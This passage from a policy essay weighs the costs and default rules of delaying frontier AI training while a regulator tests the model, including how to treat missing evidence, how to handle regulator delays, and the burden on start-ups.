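Leaving the chips idle for 30 days would cost the invented developer roughly $12.6 million, since its run costs $42 million over 100 days. Waiting would be worth that cost if it lowered the probability of $1 billion in damage, the amount California uses to define a catastrophe, by more than about 1.3 percentage points. The cost to the developer could be several times higher if it lost customers, or lower if it rented out the chips. But the damage could also be far greater than $1 billion.

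The best default depends on why the evidence is missing. If the developer withheld data or failed to provide its best model, training should not start, because otherwise the developer would benefit from withholding evidence. The developer can end the delay by providing the evidence.

When the regulator is the one that is late, an agency with too few testers would in effect impose a ban if a missed deadline counted as refusal. If it counted as permission, a government could disable the law by cutting the agency's budget. Lawmakers could compromise by letting pre-training begin on the planned date but delaying reinforcement learning until the regulator decides. The hypothetical developer could then train for 75 days while the regulator caught up, but would risk about $31.5 million on a model it might not be allowed to finish. The checkpoint tests would have to continue, since pre-training can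 also produce new abilities.

If a finished model's results are still unclear after every test, the developer should keep it out of research on its successors. Safety research could be exempt, as it is under Anthropic's 14-day wait, and might produce the missing evidence. The developer would lose research time, but letting a poorly understood model help design the next one could make the next test harder to interpret too.

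A strict default is hardest on newcomers, because established companies have earlier models that testers can examine. The start-up in the fifth case would have to wait, or else train a series of small versions and have those tested, which would cost about $3.9 million in compute at the proportions used earlier. A company with a research budget of $300 million can afford that, but the cost could be an obstacle for a smaller one. The government could reasonably pay for part of the testing, since the public also benefits from the result.
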